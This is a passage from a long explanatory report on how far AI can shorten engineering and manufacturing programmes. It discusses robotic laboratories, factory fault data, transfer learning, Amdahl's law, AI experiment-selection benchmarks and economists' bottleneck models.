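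Other laboratories are building similar systems. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has an open-source tool, AutoLabs, for automating battery experiments, according to AZoM's *Open Source AutoLabs Tool Speeds Battery Science Innovation at PNNL* (2026). Periodic Labs, the well-funded start-up, built its first laboratory around making powders, as the A-Lab did. Its main goal is a high-temperature superconductor, a material that carries current without losses, according to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*. Published measurements of the time AutoLabs or Periodic Labs has saved on batteries are hard to find.

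### What did the A-Lab make?

The A-Lab is also the best-known robot laboratory whose results have been disputed. In 2023 its team reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that it had made new compounds without human help. According to Chemistry World, the laboratory ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days and produced 41 of the 58 compounds it attempted. The targets came from a database of computed materials, and software judged each attempt by comparing the powder's X-ray pattern with the expected one.

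Leeman and colleagues reviewed all the claimed compounds, including two more that the A-Lab had made with some human help, and concluded that none was new. They argued that the software had misidentified most of the powders and that the few it identified correctly were already known.

Most of the disagreement was about where the atoms sit. The computer predictions put each element in its own fixed positions in the crystal. In a real powder, two similar metals often share the same positions at random, and chemists may have known that mixed version for years. The two versions can have almost identical X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known mixed versions.

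Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, defended the work but conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote in *Author Correction* that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction software, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake and checked the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and found the X-ray evidence for four inconclusive.

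That lowers the success rate from 71% to about 62% and leaves it unclear whether anything was discovered. The two sides still disagree about how many powders the software identified correctly. But nobody disputes that the robots mixed, heated and scanned hundreds of samples in 17 days.

A wrong identification could delay a battery company more than a slow experiment. If the robot makes a known compound and labels it as a promising new one, the team may spend months testing coin cells before it discovers the mistake. A second kind of measurement, such as a check of which elements are in the powder, would catch some of these mistakes, though that check would miss a powder with the right elements in the wrong places in its crystal structure.

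### From one good cell to a factory

The Farasis cells that Zhang and colleagues tested show how ageing can change between small cells and production cells. Most of the small public cells lost capacity at a steady or slowing rate, while most of the large ones lost it steadily for a while and then faster and faster. Some of the large cells gained capacity at first. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because the padded frames holding the cells pressed the materials closer together as the electrodes swelled. A coin cell test wouldn't have shown any of this, because coin cells aren't held in such frames.

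Following normal industry practice, Zhang and colleagues treated batches with slightly different materials or designs as different cell types. They tested several cells of each type because supposedly identical cells don't last equally long. A factory that changes a supplier or a machine setting may therefore have to repeat some of its life tests.

Mass production also reveals faults that are too rare to find in a laboratory. An 80-amp-hour cell at 3.7 volts stores about 0.3 kilowatt-hours, so a car with an 80-kilowatt-hour battery needs around 270 of them. If one cell in 10,000 had a flaw that could ruin the whole battery, such as a speck of metal between the electrodes, nearly 3% of the cars would have at least one flawed cell. A laboratory that built 123 cells would have only about a 1% chance of making a flawed one.

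AI may help factories use each machine's records to find such flaws, but *Accelerating the Battery Revolution* (2026), a review of the field, finds that AI still has limited ability to predict the reliability of the whole production process. One reason is that data from different production stages is scattered.

Finding rare flaws is a large part of why companies build pilot lines. To have a 95% chance of producing at least one cell with a flaw that affects one in 10,000, a company has to make about 30,000 cells, which takes a month at 1,000 cells a day. If engineers find the flaw and adjust a machine to prevent it, they need another month of production to check that the change worked, and longer if the flaw only shows up after the cells have been used for a while.

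## What sets the pace in manufacturing?

Other manufacturers, like battery makers, have to build thousands of products to find a rare flaw. Any factory that starts making something new has to find out why some parts come out wrong, and it may have to do so again after changing a machine or material. AI could shorten this work by learning from production-line data, but how fast it learns depends on how many parts the factory makes, how often they fail, and whether anyone recorded the cause.

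### What a production line records

Take the machine that presses the rubber seal into a valve. *FactoryNet* (2026), a dataset from ETH Zurich and five other organisations, sorts machine signals into four kinds, which for the press might be:

- Setpoint, what the controller told the machine to do, such as push the seal in by 3 mm.
- Effort, how hard the motor worked, usually measured by its current.
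- Feedback, what actually happened, such as the depth the seal reached.
- Context, the surrounding conditions, such as which batch of rubber was in use.

Further along the line, a camera may photograph the seal and a rig may check for leaks.

Few machines record all of this in the same form. *FactoryNet* used separate conversion programs for each type of machine to sort more than 300 columns of data, and one of its robots doesn't report joint speed. AI coding agents could probably write such programs quickly, but they can't recover signals that weren't recorded.

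Even complete records may not reveal the cause of a fault, because operators try to keep the settings constant. If the press always pushes with about 1,000 newtons, its records don't show what would happen at 1,200. When operators do change a setting, they usually have a reason, and that can mislead a model. Suppose they push harder whenever the rubber arrives stiff, and stiff rubber leaks more. The records will show more leaks at high force, so a model might recommend pushing less, which could make the leaks worse. To find the effect of force itself, engineers would have to vary it on purpose with the same rubber and accept some scrap.

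What counts as normal also shifts as tools wear and products change. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (2026) describes how routine changes to a rolling line's settings often set off false alarms. A program that keeps adapting to new data avoids these alarms, but it can learn to treat a real failure as normal.

### A million parts for a hundred faults

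If 100 in every million valves are faulty, a plant that makes 1,000 valves a day needs 1,000 days to produce 100 faulty ones. If there are 20 kinds of fault, that gives an average of five examples of each. A kind that accounts for 1% of faults has a 37% chance of not appearing among those 100.

Rare faults also make false alarms a serious problem. If 100 valves in a million are faulty, an inspection model that catches 99% of faulty valves and wrongly rejects 1% of good ones would catch 99 faulty valves and reject 9,999 good ones. Fewer than one in a hundred rejected valves would be faulty. For half of them to be faulty, the model could wrongly reject no more than about one good valve in 10,000.

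Checking a repair takes time too. If engineers think a new setting has halved the fault rate, they need roughly 200,000 more valves to have a good chance of confirming it. They would expect about 20 faults in that many valves at the old rate and ten at the new one. Making that many takes 200 days at 1,000 valves a day, but two days at 100,000 a day. An AI model that suggested the right setting in a second would not shorten either test, though it could reduce the number of wrong settings the plant tests first.

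Engineers can sometimes measure something that varies from part to part, such as the leak rate, instead of counting faults. A thousand leak rates may show a small improvement that a thousand pass-or-fail results would not. This works only if the measurement is closely related to the fault.

### Learning from healthy runs

Good parts are plentiful, so a model can learn what normal operation looks like and flag anything different. This worked in a well-documented case with a robot arm that picks up and places objects, although researchers caused the faults deliberately and the arm was not on a working production line.

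*FactoryNet* trained small neural networks on 948 healthy runs of this robot to predict some of its signals from others. It then tested them on 419 healthy runs and 755 faulty runs covering 12 kinds of fault, treating a large prediction error as a sign of a fault. The score is the chance that a faulty run has a larger prediction error than a healthy one, so guessing scores 50%.

| What the network received | What it predicted | Score |
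|---|---|---|
| 18 commanded positions, speeds and accelerations | Readings from torque sensors | 94.8% |
| The same 18 commands | Motor torque | 82.8% |
| All 124 other signals | Motor torque | 76.2% |
| The same 18 commands | Actual joint positions and speeds | 61.3% |

The joint positions revealed little about the fault, probably because the controller pushes harder when something gets in the way and so keeps the arm close to its planned path. The extra effort shows up in the torque. Giving the network every signal made it worse at detecting faults, perhaps because some inputs already contained the fault's effects and so helped it predict the abnormal torque correctly.

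The data was usable because it included both the commands and the robot's response, and because somebody had labelled every fault in the test runs. A factory could collect the healthy runs in an ordinary week or two. It would still need some faults to test the model, and may have to cause them deliberately.

### Why does a model fail on the next line?

A model that works on one machine may not work on another. *FactoryNet* found that what a model learned on one robot carried over to others in the same family, but rarely to robots from another manufacturer.

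Camera-based inspection has similar problems. In *Cross-Scenario Industrial Defect Detection via Domain-Robust Training and Metric-Aligned Selection*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) describe their entry in a contest to find defects on industrial boards under unfamiliar lighting, dirt and line conditions. They trained their detector to cope with such changes, but it scored only 0.564 overall and 0.696 for screening.

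Textile factories show why two lines that do the same job can produce such different data. In *Energy-Efficient Prediction in Textile Manufacturing*, Chen, Chiu and colleagues (2025) studied the machines that dry fabric and set its shape with heat. Two lines may have machines from different manufacturers, so the same temperature setting gives different results. They may also have different sensors, so a model trained on the first line needs inputs that the second can't provide. A line with newly installed sensors may have records of only a few fabrics.

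Chen and colleagues dealt with this through transfer learning. They trained a model on a production line with plenty of data, then adjusted it with a little data from the new line. An extra layer in the network converted the new line's sensor readings into a form the original model could use. They made several adjusted models, retraining different layers in each, and combined their predictions so that one bad adjustment would do less harm. The method predicted electricity use and fabric quality 5.66% more accurately than ordinary networks, and helped most when only 20 to 40% of the new line's data was available.

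That gain is useful but small compared with the gain from pretraining in airflow simulation, where eight examples could replace 64. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison. One likely reason is that the same equations apply to every simulated car, whereas two drying machines can differ in ways that nobody has measured.

### What a foundry doesn't write down

Transfer learning requires at least one production line with good records, and some industries have hardly any. At the Semafor event in November 2026, Jeff Bezos gave the example of precision casting, in which workers pour molten metal into a mould. According to 宇航猿, he said that experienced workers still look for cracks in X-ray images or CT scans by eye, then use their experience to decide where to add insulation to the mould before trying again. Many traditional factories lack even basic digital monitoring equipment.

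The insulation helps because metal shrinks as it freezes. If a thin section freezes first, it can cut off the supply of liquid metal to a thicker section behind it, which then shrinks and leaves a hole or a crack. Insulating the thin section keeps the path open for longer. A simulation can predict which section will freeze last, but it needs a figure for how quickly heat passes from this metal into this mould, and that depends on details such as the mould's coating.

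AI could probably learn to find cracks in castings much faster than it could learn where to put the insulation. Finding a crack in an X-ray is image recognition, and a foundry that kept its scans and had its experts label them could soon build a training set. Deciding where to put the insulation is harder to learn because a model needs data from before and after each change. A foundry that gets a casting right on the eighth attempt has made only seven changes, and may have recorded none of them. If each attempt takes a week, a model that reduced eight attempts to four would save a month.

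Casting is also only one of many manufacturing processes. In the June interview with CNBC, Bezos said there are thousands, including hundreds of kinds of welding. Records from a foundry would presumably be little help with welding.

### Why do owners keep process data private?

Where good records exist, their owners have a strong reason not to share them. A competitor can buy a valve, measure it and copy its shape, but can't see how hot the metal was or how long the rubber cured. Those settings may have taken years of scrapped parts to find, and they can be the main reason one plant wastes less than another. This is presumably why Bezos advises against sharing unique data, although Prometheus needs such data.

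One way to get the data is to buy the companies that own it. Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026) mentions a reported effort to raise $100 billion for an affiliated company that would buy older industrial businesses and feed their data into Prometheus. The founders declined to discuss the effort in June. By November, according to 宇航猿, Bezos was saying that Prometheus would invest in some of the companies that use its tools but would also have to work with thousands of outside companies.

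Federated training is meant to let companies learn from each other's data without handing it over. Each factory trains a copy of the same model on its own records and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a central computer, which averages them and sends out an improved model. If ten valve plants each had 100 faults on record, the shared model could learn from 1,000 without any plant waiting ten times as long to record that many itself. But the plants would need compatible sensors and similar faults, and the parameter changes can reveal something about the underlying data. Measured gains from competing manufacturers that have tried this are hard to find.

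Simulated faults avoid the privacy problem, but the *FactoryNet* results suggest that simulation works better for normal operation than for faults. A model trained only on simulated robots was about two thirds as good as one trained on real recordings at recognising which stage of a task a real robot had reached. For faults, the ordinary simulator gave no detectable signal on either of two real robots. Adjusting the simulator to reproduce the real motor current made one kind of fault detectable, an unexpected extra weight.

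The simulated faults were also easier to detect than real ones. The team discarded 5,138 of the 37,500 simulated runs with a fault, about one in seven, because the fault left no measurable trace. That was sensible, since a model can't learn from an invisible fault, but a factory may have to deal with faults that are nearly invisible.

### Thirty-four experiments on a chip-making process

When a company can't borrow data or simulate it, it can add what its engineers already know. Wang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a Samsung-funded study, *Knowledge-guided generative surrogate modeling for high-dimensional design optimization under scarce data*. They used real data from a semiconductor process that etches deep, narrow holes in a wafer with plasma. The holes should have straight sides, but tend to come out too wide near the top and too narrow lower down.

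Engineers can adjust 17 settings, including times, temperatures, pressure and gas flows. Testing every combination of just two values per setting would take 131,072 experiments, and the team had 34. Each experiment gave five measurements of the holes' quality.

A standard way to fit so few results is to add up smooth bumps:

prediction(x) = w₁ × bump(distance from x to c₁) + w₂ × bump(distance from x to c₂) + …

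Here x is a set of settings, each c is the centre of a bump, and each w is its height. With one bump centred on each experiment, only one set of heights matches all the results. The new method, RBF-Gen, uses more bumps than experiments, so countless sets of heights match the results, and the curves they produce differ only between the experiments. A small neural network then learns to choose heights that produce curves that also fit the engineers' rules. If the engineers know that more time makes a hole wider, for example, training penalises any curve that shows the hole narrowing with time. The engineers specified whether the measurement rises or falls as the setting increases for 53 of the 85 pairs of setting and measurement.

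Wang and colleagues trained on 32 of the 34 experiments and predicted the other two, repeating this for all 561 possible pairs. The table shows the average relative error.

| Measurement | Without the engineers' rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 32% |
| 2 | 17% | 39% |
| 3 | 9% | 45% |
| 4 | 149% | 60% |
| 5 | 65% | 25% |
| Average | 56% | 50% |

The rules helped a lot on three measurements but made the relative error much worse on the other two. Wang and colleagues call performance on those two "comparable", which is fairer for the absolute errors, since they rose by only 3% and 19%. The extra misses probably came where the true value was small, which makes the relative error larger. Using the rules only for the three measurements they improved would cut the average error to 29%, though that figure understates the error to expect on new data because the choice is made after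 seeing the results.

A model with a 29% error is still too inaccurate to replace an etching experiment, but it might help engineers choose the next one. The study measured only prediction accuracy, so it doesn't show how many experiments the method would save. The benefit may also fade as data accumulates. On a simulated beam, the rules led to better designs when there was one training example per design variable, but worse designs when there were two.

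Secrecy also limits this work. The published tables list the settings as "Variable 1" to "Variable 17", so an engineer at another chip company can reuse the method but not the rules.

### What happened to plants that adopted AI?

A better model doesn't necessarily make a plant more productive. The broadest evidence comes from a compulsory US Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of the plants used AI in 2021, before companies had tools like ChatGPT. The survey covered uses such as machine vision, maintenance and sales forecasting.

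*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary paper, uses that survey and a second set of about 55,000 manufacturing firms to examine how AI adopters performed. It measures productivity as output relative to the workers, machines and materials a plant uses. Among otherwise similar plants, those that used one standard deviation more AI were 1.33% less productive. In the second set, firms that took up AI between 2012 and 2017 lost about 2% in productivity for the same increase in AI use.

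A third estimate is far larger, a loss of 44%. It applies to plants that adopted AI only because they happened to have the expertise, about 3% of the sample. McElheran and colleagues estimated it by comparing plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did not. The second group used only about 8% more AI, so the method greatly magnifies a small difference in productivity, along with any flaw in the comparison. This makes the size of the effect less believable than its direction.

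Productivity may have fallen because the plants were rearranging production around the new system. Their other records show that adopters held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, as one would expect during such a change. Plants at least 25 years old did worst. Many gave up practices that had worked well, such as having shop-floor workers review performance figures and making sure they knew the production targets. By the study's estimate, the loss of these practices explains about half of the older plants' loss in productivity. Like the people who read X-rays in a foundry, those workers may well have known things that no sensor recorded.

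Some firms recovered from the early losses. Firms that were using AI by 2017 and were still operating in 2021 had grown faster in sales, employment and output per worker. Each additional standard deviation of AI use was associated with 0.8% more employment growth over the four years, while employment in the whole sector fell by 1.5%. Among younger plants, it was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker. These figures leave out firms that closed, and the surveys don't record exactly when each firm adopted AI, so they don't show how long recovery took.

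AI agents might make the early stage cheaper, since they can write much of the software that connects machines and cleans up their data. A lack of expertise should also matter less, although managers in 2021 complained about it less often (12%) than about cost (43%) or not knowing what to use AI for (28%).

The type of production also mattered. Plants that make large amounts of a few products in a continuous flow had smaller early losses. At job shops, which make small batches to order, expertise did not lead to more use of AI, probably because they rarely make enough of one product to train a model. For example, if a shop makes 20 valves and then switches to pump housings, the same fault may never occur twice.

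## How much faster can a whole programme become if design takes hours?

In aerospace, batteries and manufacturing, AI speeds up design and calculation far more than it speeds up building and testing. How much sooner the finished product arrives depends on how much of the original schedule each took, and can be estimated with Amdahl's law, a formula computer designers have had since 1967.

### Amdahl's law

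Gene Amdahl was thinking about computer programs that could share only part of their work among several processors. The same formula fits any job in which one part gets faster and the rest doesn't:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, s is how many times faster that part becomes (the task speed-up), and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes (the end-to-end speed-up). S can never exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s gets. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) notes this limit when applying the formula to AI agents.

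Take an invented product that needs four years of design, two of building prototypes, three of testing and one of approval. AI then makes the design 100 times faster, so p is 0.4 and s is 100:

S = 1 / (0.6 + 0.004) = 1.66

With design cut from four years to 15 days, the product arrives after just over six years instead of ten, about 1.7 times as fast. Cutting design to 12 hours, the figure Prometheus's founders gave for a chip or a valve, would make it about 2,900 times faster than the original four years, but the product would arrive only two weeks earlier than with a 15-day design.

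Prometheus is aiming for a speedup much greater than 1.7 times. Bezos told Axios that getting 10% more thrust from an existing jet engine could take ten years, and that the company wants to make the cycle from idea to product at least ten times faster. The table shows what a tenfold speedup would require in the invented programme.

| Stage | Today | Design 100 times faster | Other stages halved too | Finished in a year |
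|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 48 months | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Building prototypes | 24 months | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Testing | 36 months | 36 | 18 | 5.5 |
| Approval | 12 months | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 120 months | 72.5 | 36.5 | 12 |
| Speed-up | – | 1.7 | 3.3 | 10 |

To finish in a year, the team would have to make building, testing and approval each at least six times faster. If the regulator still needed 12 months, a one-year programme would be impossible.

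Zihao Wang's *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) does a similar calculation for computer chips, with invented figures for each stage. In the middle scenario, design becomes four times faster and checking twice as fast, but manufacturing hardly speeds up. The whole project, up to a tested chip, becomes 1.47 times faster. In the most optimistic scenario, it becomes twice as fast. Manufacturing is slow because a wafer spends an average of about 12 weeks in the factory, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips, according to 2021 industry figures that Wang cites. Chip companies have made some of the calculations for the factory's masks 40 to 60 times faster, but the wafers still have to go through the same machines.

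### Do the steps stay the same?

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed split between the work that speeds up and the work that doesn't, as *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) points out in an argument about computer hardware. In engineering, the split can change because a better design may need less building and testing.

The labels in a schedule can also mislead, because much of the work listed as testing is office work. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) describes experiments stalling while researchers analyse data, plan the next step or coordinate equipment at different sites. The GE9X's test engines likewise ran for only a small part of their certification programme. Suppose that 24 of the 36 months of testing in the invented programme are spent on planning, analysis and reports, and that AI can speed those up as much as design. Then p rises from 0.4 to 0.6,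 and the programme's maximum speedup rises from 1.7 times to 2.5 times.

Better design may also reduce the number of prototypes needed. Suppose the five years of building and testing consist of five one-year rounds, each with a new prototype. If a better first design cut the five rounds to two, the programme would take 36.5 months, a speed-up of 3.3. If the first prototype passed every test, it would take 24.5 months, a speed-up of 4.9. Avoiding failures could save more time than faster design does. Even a perfect first design, though, would still need a year of building and testing and a year of approval.

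Better checking may save chip projects a lot of time, even if it makes the design stage longer. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14% of chip projects reported success with their first manufactured version. Suppose a second version delays a project by six months, and better checking cuts the chance of needing one from 86% to 43%. The average project then finishes 2.6 months sooner, or 1.6 months sooner if the extra checking takes a month.

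A team can also save tests by working out which old results still apply after a change. Last month's wear test on a valve's seal is probably still good if engineers alter the flange that bolts the valve to its pipe, but not if they change the seal's rubber. Wang gives an invented example in which producing a design takes 20 units of time, coordination and review take 10, and checks take 70. Producing the design 20 times faster cuts the total from 100 units to 81. If the team can also reuse three quarters of its old checks, at a cost of 4 units of time for keeping track of them, the total falls to 32.5, about a third of the original. But some changes affect almost everything. An engine with 10% more thrust would probably run hotter or spin faster, so few of its old durability results would carry over unchanged.

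Steps can also overlap. If the approval work ran alongside the last six months of testing, the product would arrive six months sooner. But overlap that already exists reduces the speedup from AI. If the team used to do the last year of design while the workshop built the first prototypes, the old programme took nine years instead of ten, and near-instant design makes it only 1.5 times faster.

### Can AI choose better experiments?

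Fewer tests would be enough if the team learned more from each one. The best measurement of how well AI chooses experiments comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The AI system under test could only describe experiments and interpret the results. The same second AI system always wrote the code and ran it on a single GPU, with a limit of 40 hours of GPU time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two to a problem, and *TasteVal* compared the AI system with the best human attempt at each problem.

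Claude Opus 5.5 used its experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would need about 17 hours to reach a result that took the expert all 40. Because the experiments ran one after another, this would save waiting time as well as money. A team with a slow wear test needs to save waiting time.

If the same gain applied to all five years of building and testing in the invented programme, that work would take 26 months. With near-instant design and a year of approval, the whole programme would take 38.6 months, a 3.1-fold speed-up. Physical experiments will probably give a smaller gain.

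Scoring a result in *TasteVal* usually took less than ten minutes, and the scores had little noise. Physical tests are slower and noisier, and AI systems seem to handle noise badly. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. An engineer who did the same might adopt a new seal because one sample happened to last longer.

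The AI also knew exactly what it was trying to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the older Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. That drop is uncertain with so few problems, and the experts always had a score to work with. But engineers often lack a clear score too, because they want to know how a product will hold up over years of use and have to rely on a test that approximates it.

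Changing an experiment on a computer takes only new code, while changing a valve may require a new mould, so the most informative experiment may also be the slowest to set up. None of the 540 AI-written solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified contained a component new to the research literature, and most of the more efficient runs combined known methods. Combining known methods may well be enough to improve a valve, but perhaps not to design a new kind of engine.

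But slow tests give an AI system plenty of time to think. Opus 5.0 was 1.38 times as efficient when it had to keep working between experiments, although the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) is wide enough that there may be no gain. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, so spending a few hundred dollars on extra thinking before a $2,300 wear test would be well worth it.

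If an AI system can predict a test's result, the team can also skip the test. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the highest accuracy that random noise allows. Robotic laboratories have also reported savings from choosing physical experiments well, though mostly compared with choosing them at random.

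### More designs for the same test rigs

Faster design can also slow a project down, if it sends more candidates to the same rigs. Wang gives a simple condition for avoiding this:

designs per week × share sent for testing × weeks per test ÷ number of rigs < 1

Ten valve rigs finish about six wear tests a week. If an AI agent produces 30 promising designs a week, the team can test no more than one in five. If the team submits 12 a week, the queue grows by six every week. After ten weeks, a new design has to wait another ten for a free rig, so testing it takes longer than it would have before the team used the agent.

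So choosing becomes a larger part of the team's job. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an imaginary search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to reduce them to 40. The laboratory selects six to make, and only two fit into the schedule of the instrument that measures them. DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which runs many such instruments and so benefits if they are seen as important, but the valve example shows the same pattern.

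A simulation that picks two candidates out of 10,000 can pick two with the same flaw. If the solver doesn't model seal wear, every valve it ranks highly may wear out early, and testing two of them would waste both slots. DeBardeleben therefore suggests reserving some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the other experiments. The valve team, for example, might use one of the ten rigs to test a design that the simulation ranked low.

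Engineers could also use the extra designs to make a better product. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions Gustafson's law, the usual reply to Amdahl's, which is that people with faster computers tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. An engine maker might keep its design stage at four years and compare far more layouts. The programme would take just as long, but the engine might burn less fuel.

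### Can intelligence get around the slow steps?

Some people expect AI to remove the slow steps rather than wait for them. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. It would have no body but could direct laboratories and people. Amodei runs Anthropic, which is trying to build such systems.

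He asks how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots, and a project may likewise be short of something that intelligence can't supply. The limits he lists include missing data, unpredictable systems, laws and human habits, the laws of physics, and the speed of the outside world. Hardware and materials take time to respond, he writes, and many experiments have to be done in sequence, so a large project may have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

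This is close to Amdahl's law, except that Amodei expects the limits to loosen over time as AI invents better instruments and new kinds of experiment. His evidence comes from biology, where he argues that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive much of the progress, and that scientists could have made many of them years earlier. He thinks that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times faster. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei machines of loving grace* finds even this too cautious, and doubts that anyone can be confident a bottleneck has no way around it.

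Engineering has similar examples. The discovery that a battery cell's first 100 cycles can predict its life cut a 40-day test to four days. A similar test for the valve would need a sensor fine enough to measure how much rubber the seal loses in its first 1,000 openings. The test would take less than three hours instead of eleven and a half days. Engineers would still have to run full tests to show that early wear predicts total life, and repeat some of them for a different rubber.

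Many economists are more doubtful. They argue that the slowest or scarcest inputs limit output. They call this idea weak links, or the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the economist Charles Jones points out that the computer on an ordinary desk now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person using it is not 100 million times more productive.

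Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn this into a model of the whole economy. Everything in it depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is below one, every task is essential, and an infinite amount of some tasks still gives a finite amount of output. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up a share c of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output then grows by a factor of

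(1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely good software would raise total output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, perfecting the tasks that account for a third of the economy (roughly half of all paid work) would raise output by 18%. The result depends heavily on σ, since the same change would raise output by 50% at 0.5 and more than triple it at 0.75.

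When σ is exactly 0.5, the formula becomes 1/(1 − c), which has the same form as the ceiling in Amdahl's law. The formula measures output and Amdahl's law measures time, but the comparison helps to explain σ. σ is high, and fast design is worth a lot, if good simulations can replace many of the physical tests, but it is low if every design needs the same tests anyway.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would have been lost. The figure is rough, because it falls to 57% with a lower σ and relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks businesses had automated and when. Still, it suggests that using machines for more tasks matters more than making them better at the old ones. In the invented programme, too, using AI for the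 tests would achieve far more than cutting design from 15 days to 12 hours.

The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Amodei accepts that slow inputs limit progress at first, and Jones and Tonetti find that growth can explode once machines have taken over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that a real acceleration requires automating the vast majority of these links.

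They disagree about how quickly that will happen. Amodei starts from an AI system that can do nearly everything a scientist does, and expects it to invent ways around the obstacles. Jones and Tonetti assume that machines will take over the remaining tasks at a pace based on past automation, even in the case where the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the dispute largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), objects that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow for.

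Another economist, Benjamin Jones, suggests settling such questions field by field in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). The gain depends on what share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the remaining bottlenecks are. For one valve or engine that has to pass today's tests, the bottlenecks are strong and the economists' argument seems right. Over several generations of products, Amodei's argument becomes more convincing, because engineers can redesign the tests too.

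### Building more places to test

A company that can't shorten its tests can run more of them at once. To test 12 valve designs a week instead of six, it needs at least 20 rigs. At $200 a day each, the ten extra rigs cost $730,000 a year. They get rid of the queue for testing, which may be the main delay for a company with many projects.

Adding more rigs brings smaller and smaller gains. Suppose the team looking for the thinnest seal that survives its wear test has 1,000 thicknesses to choose from instead of 16. With more rigs, it can divide the remaining range more finely in each round.

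| Rigs | Rounds | Tests | Cost at $2,300 a test | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | $23,000 | 116 days |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | $62,100 | 35 days |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | $142,600 | 23 days |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | $2.3 million | 12 days |

The first eight extra rigs save 81 days for $39,100 in tests. The last 968 save less than 12 days and cost over $2 million. Extra rigs would be more useful for a product with many interacting settings.

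Companies don't have to own all this equipment. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes automated and contract laboratories that work as programmable services, so an AI agent could order an experiment much as it now calls software. A small firm could then rent 31 rigs for three weeks instead of buying them. The paper predicts that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how well they can clear such bottlenecks.

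This works best for standard tests on standard samples. DeBardeleben similarly argues that laboratories in which AI runs the experiments help less with work that depends on large facilities or unique observations. A battery laboratory can fill a room with identical test channels, but an engine maker that wants to double its testing has to build more engines and get another stand built for large engines. Public prices for such stands are hard to find.

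## How soon are the gains likely to arrive?

Published forecasts put large gains anywhere from about ten years to several decades away, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. Some predict how quickly companies will develop new products, while others predict how many goods factories will make or how quickly companies will adopt AI.

### Ten years or several decades?

In the June 2026 CNBC interview, Jeff Bezos said that change would come "piece by piece" and that people would see very significant progress in about ten years. When the interviewer asked whether Prometheus could cut a jet engine programme from ten years to as little as one, both Bezos and Vik Bajaj said yes but did not say when. Bezos also said the project was "not a done deal".

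Bajaj divided an engine programme into design, years of building prototypes to prove that the design works, and manufacture. Prometheus hopes to do much of the proving by simulating the physics and the manufacturing processes on a computer. The ten-year forecast therefore depends on simulations becoming accurate enough to replace most prototypes. Bezos cites internal tests in which the company ran some simulations much faster than usual. That speed is useful, but simulations must also be accurate to replace prototypes.

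An engine programme that began in June 2026 and kept to the old pace would finish in 2036, at the end of Bezos's ten years. Simpler products such as pumps will therefore test the forecast much sooner.

Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. *AI as Normal Technology*, his presentation of work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, draws on research into how earlier inventions spread. Somebody has to turn a capable model into a reliable product, and then companies have to buy it, learn to use it and reorganise their work around it. The forecast assumes that these steps will take roughly as long with AI as they did with earlier technologies.

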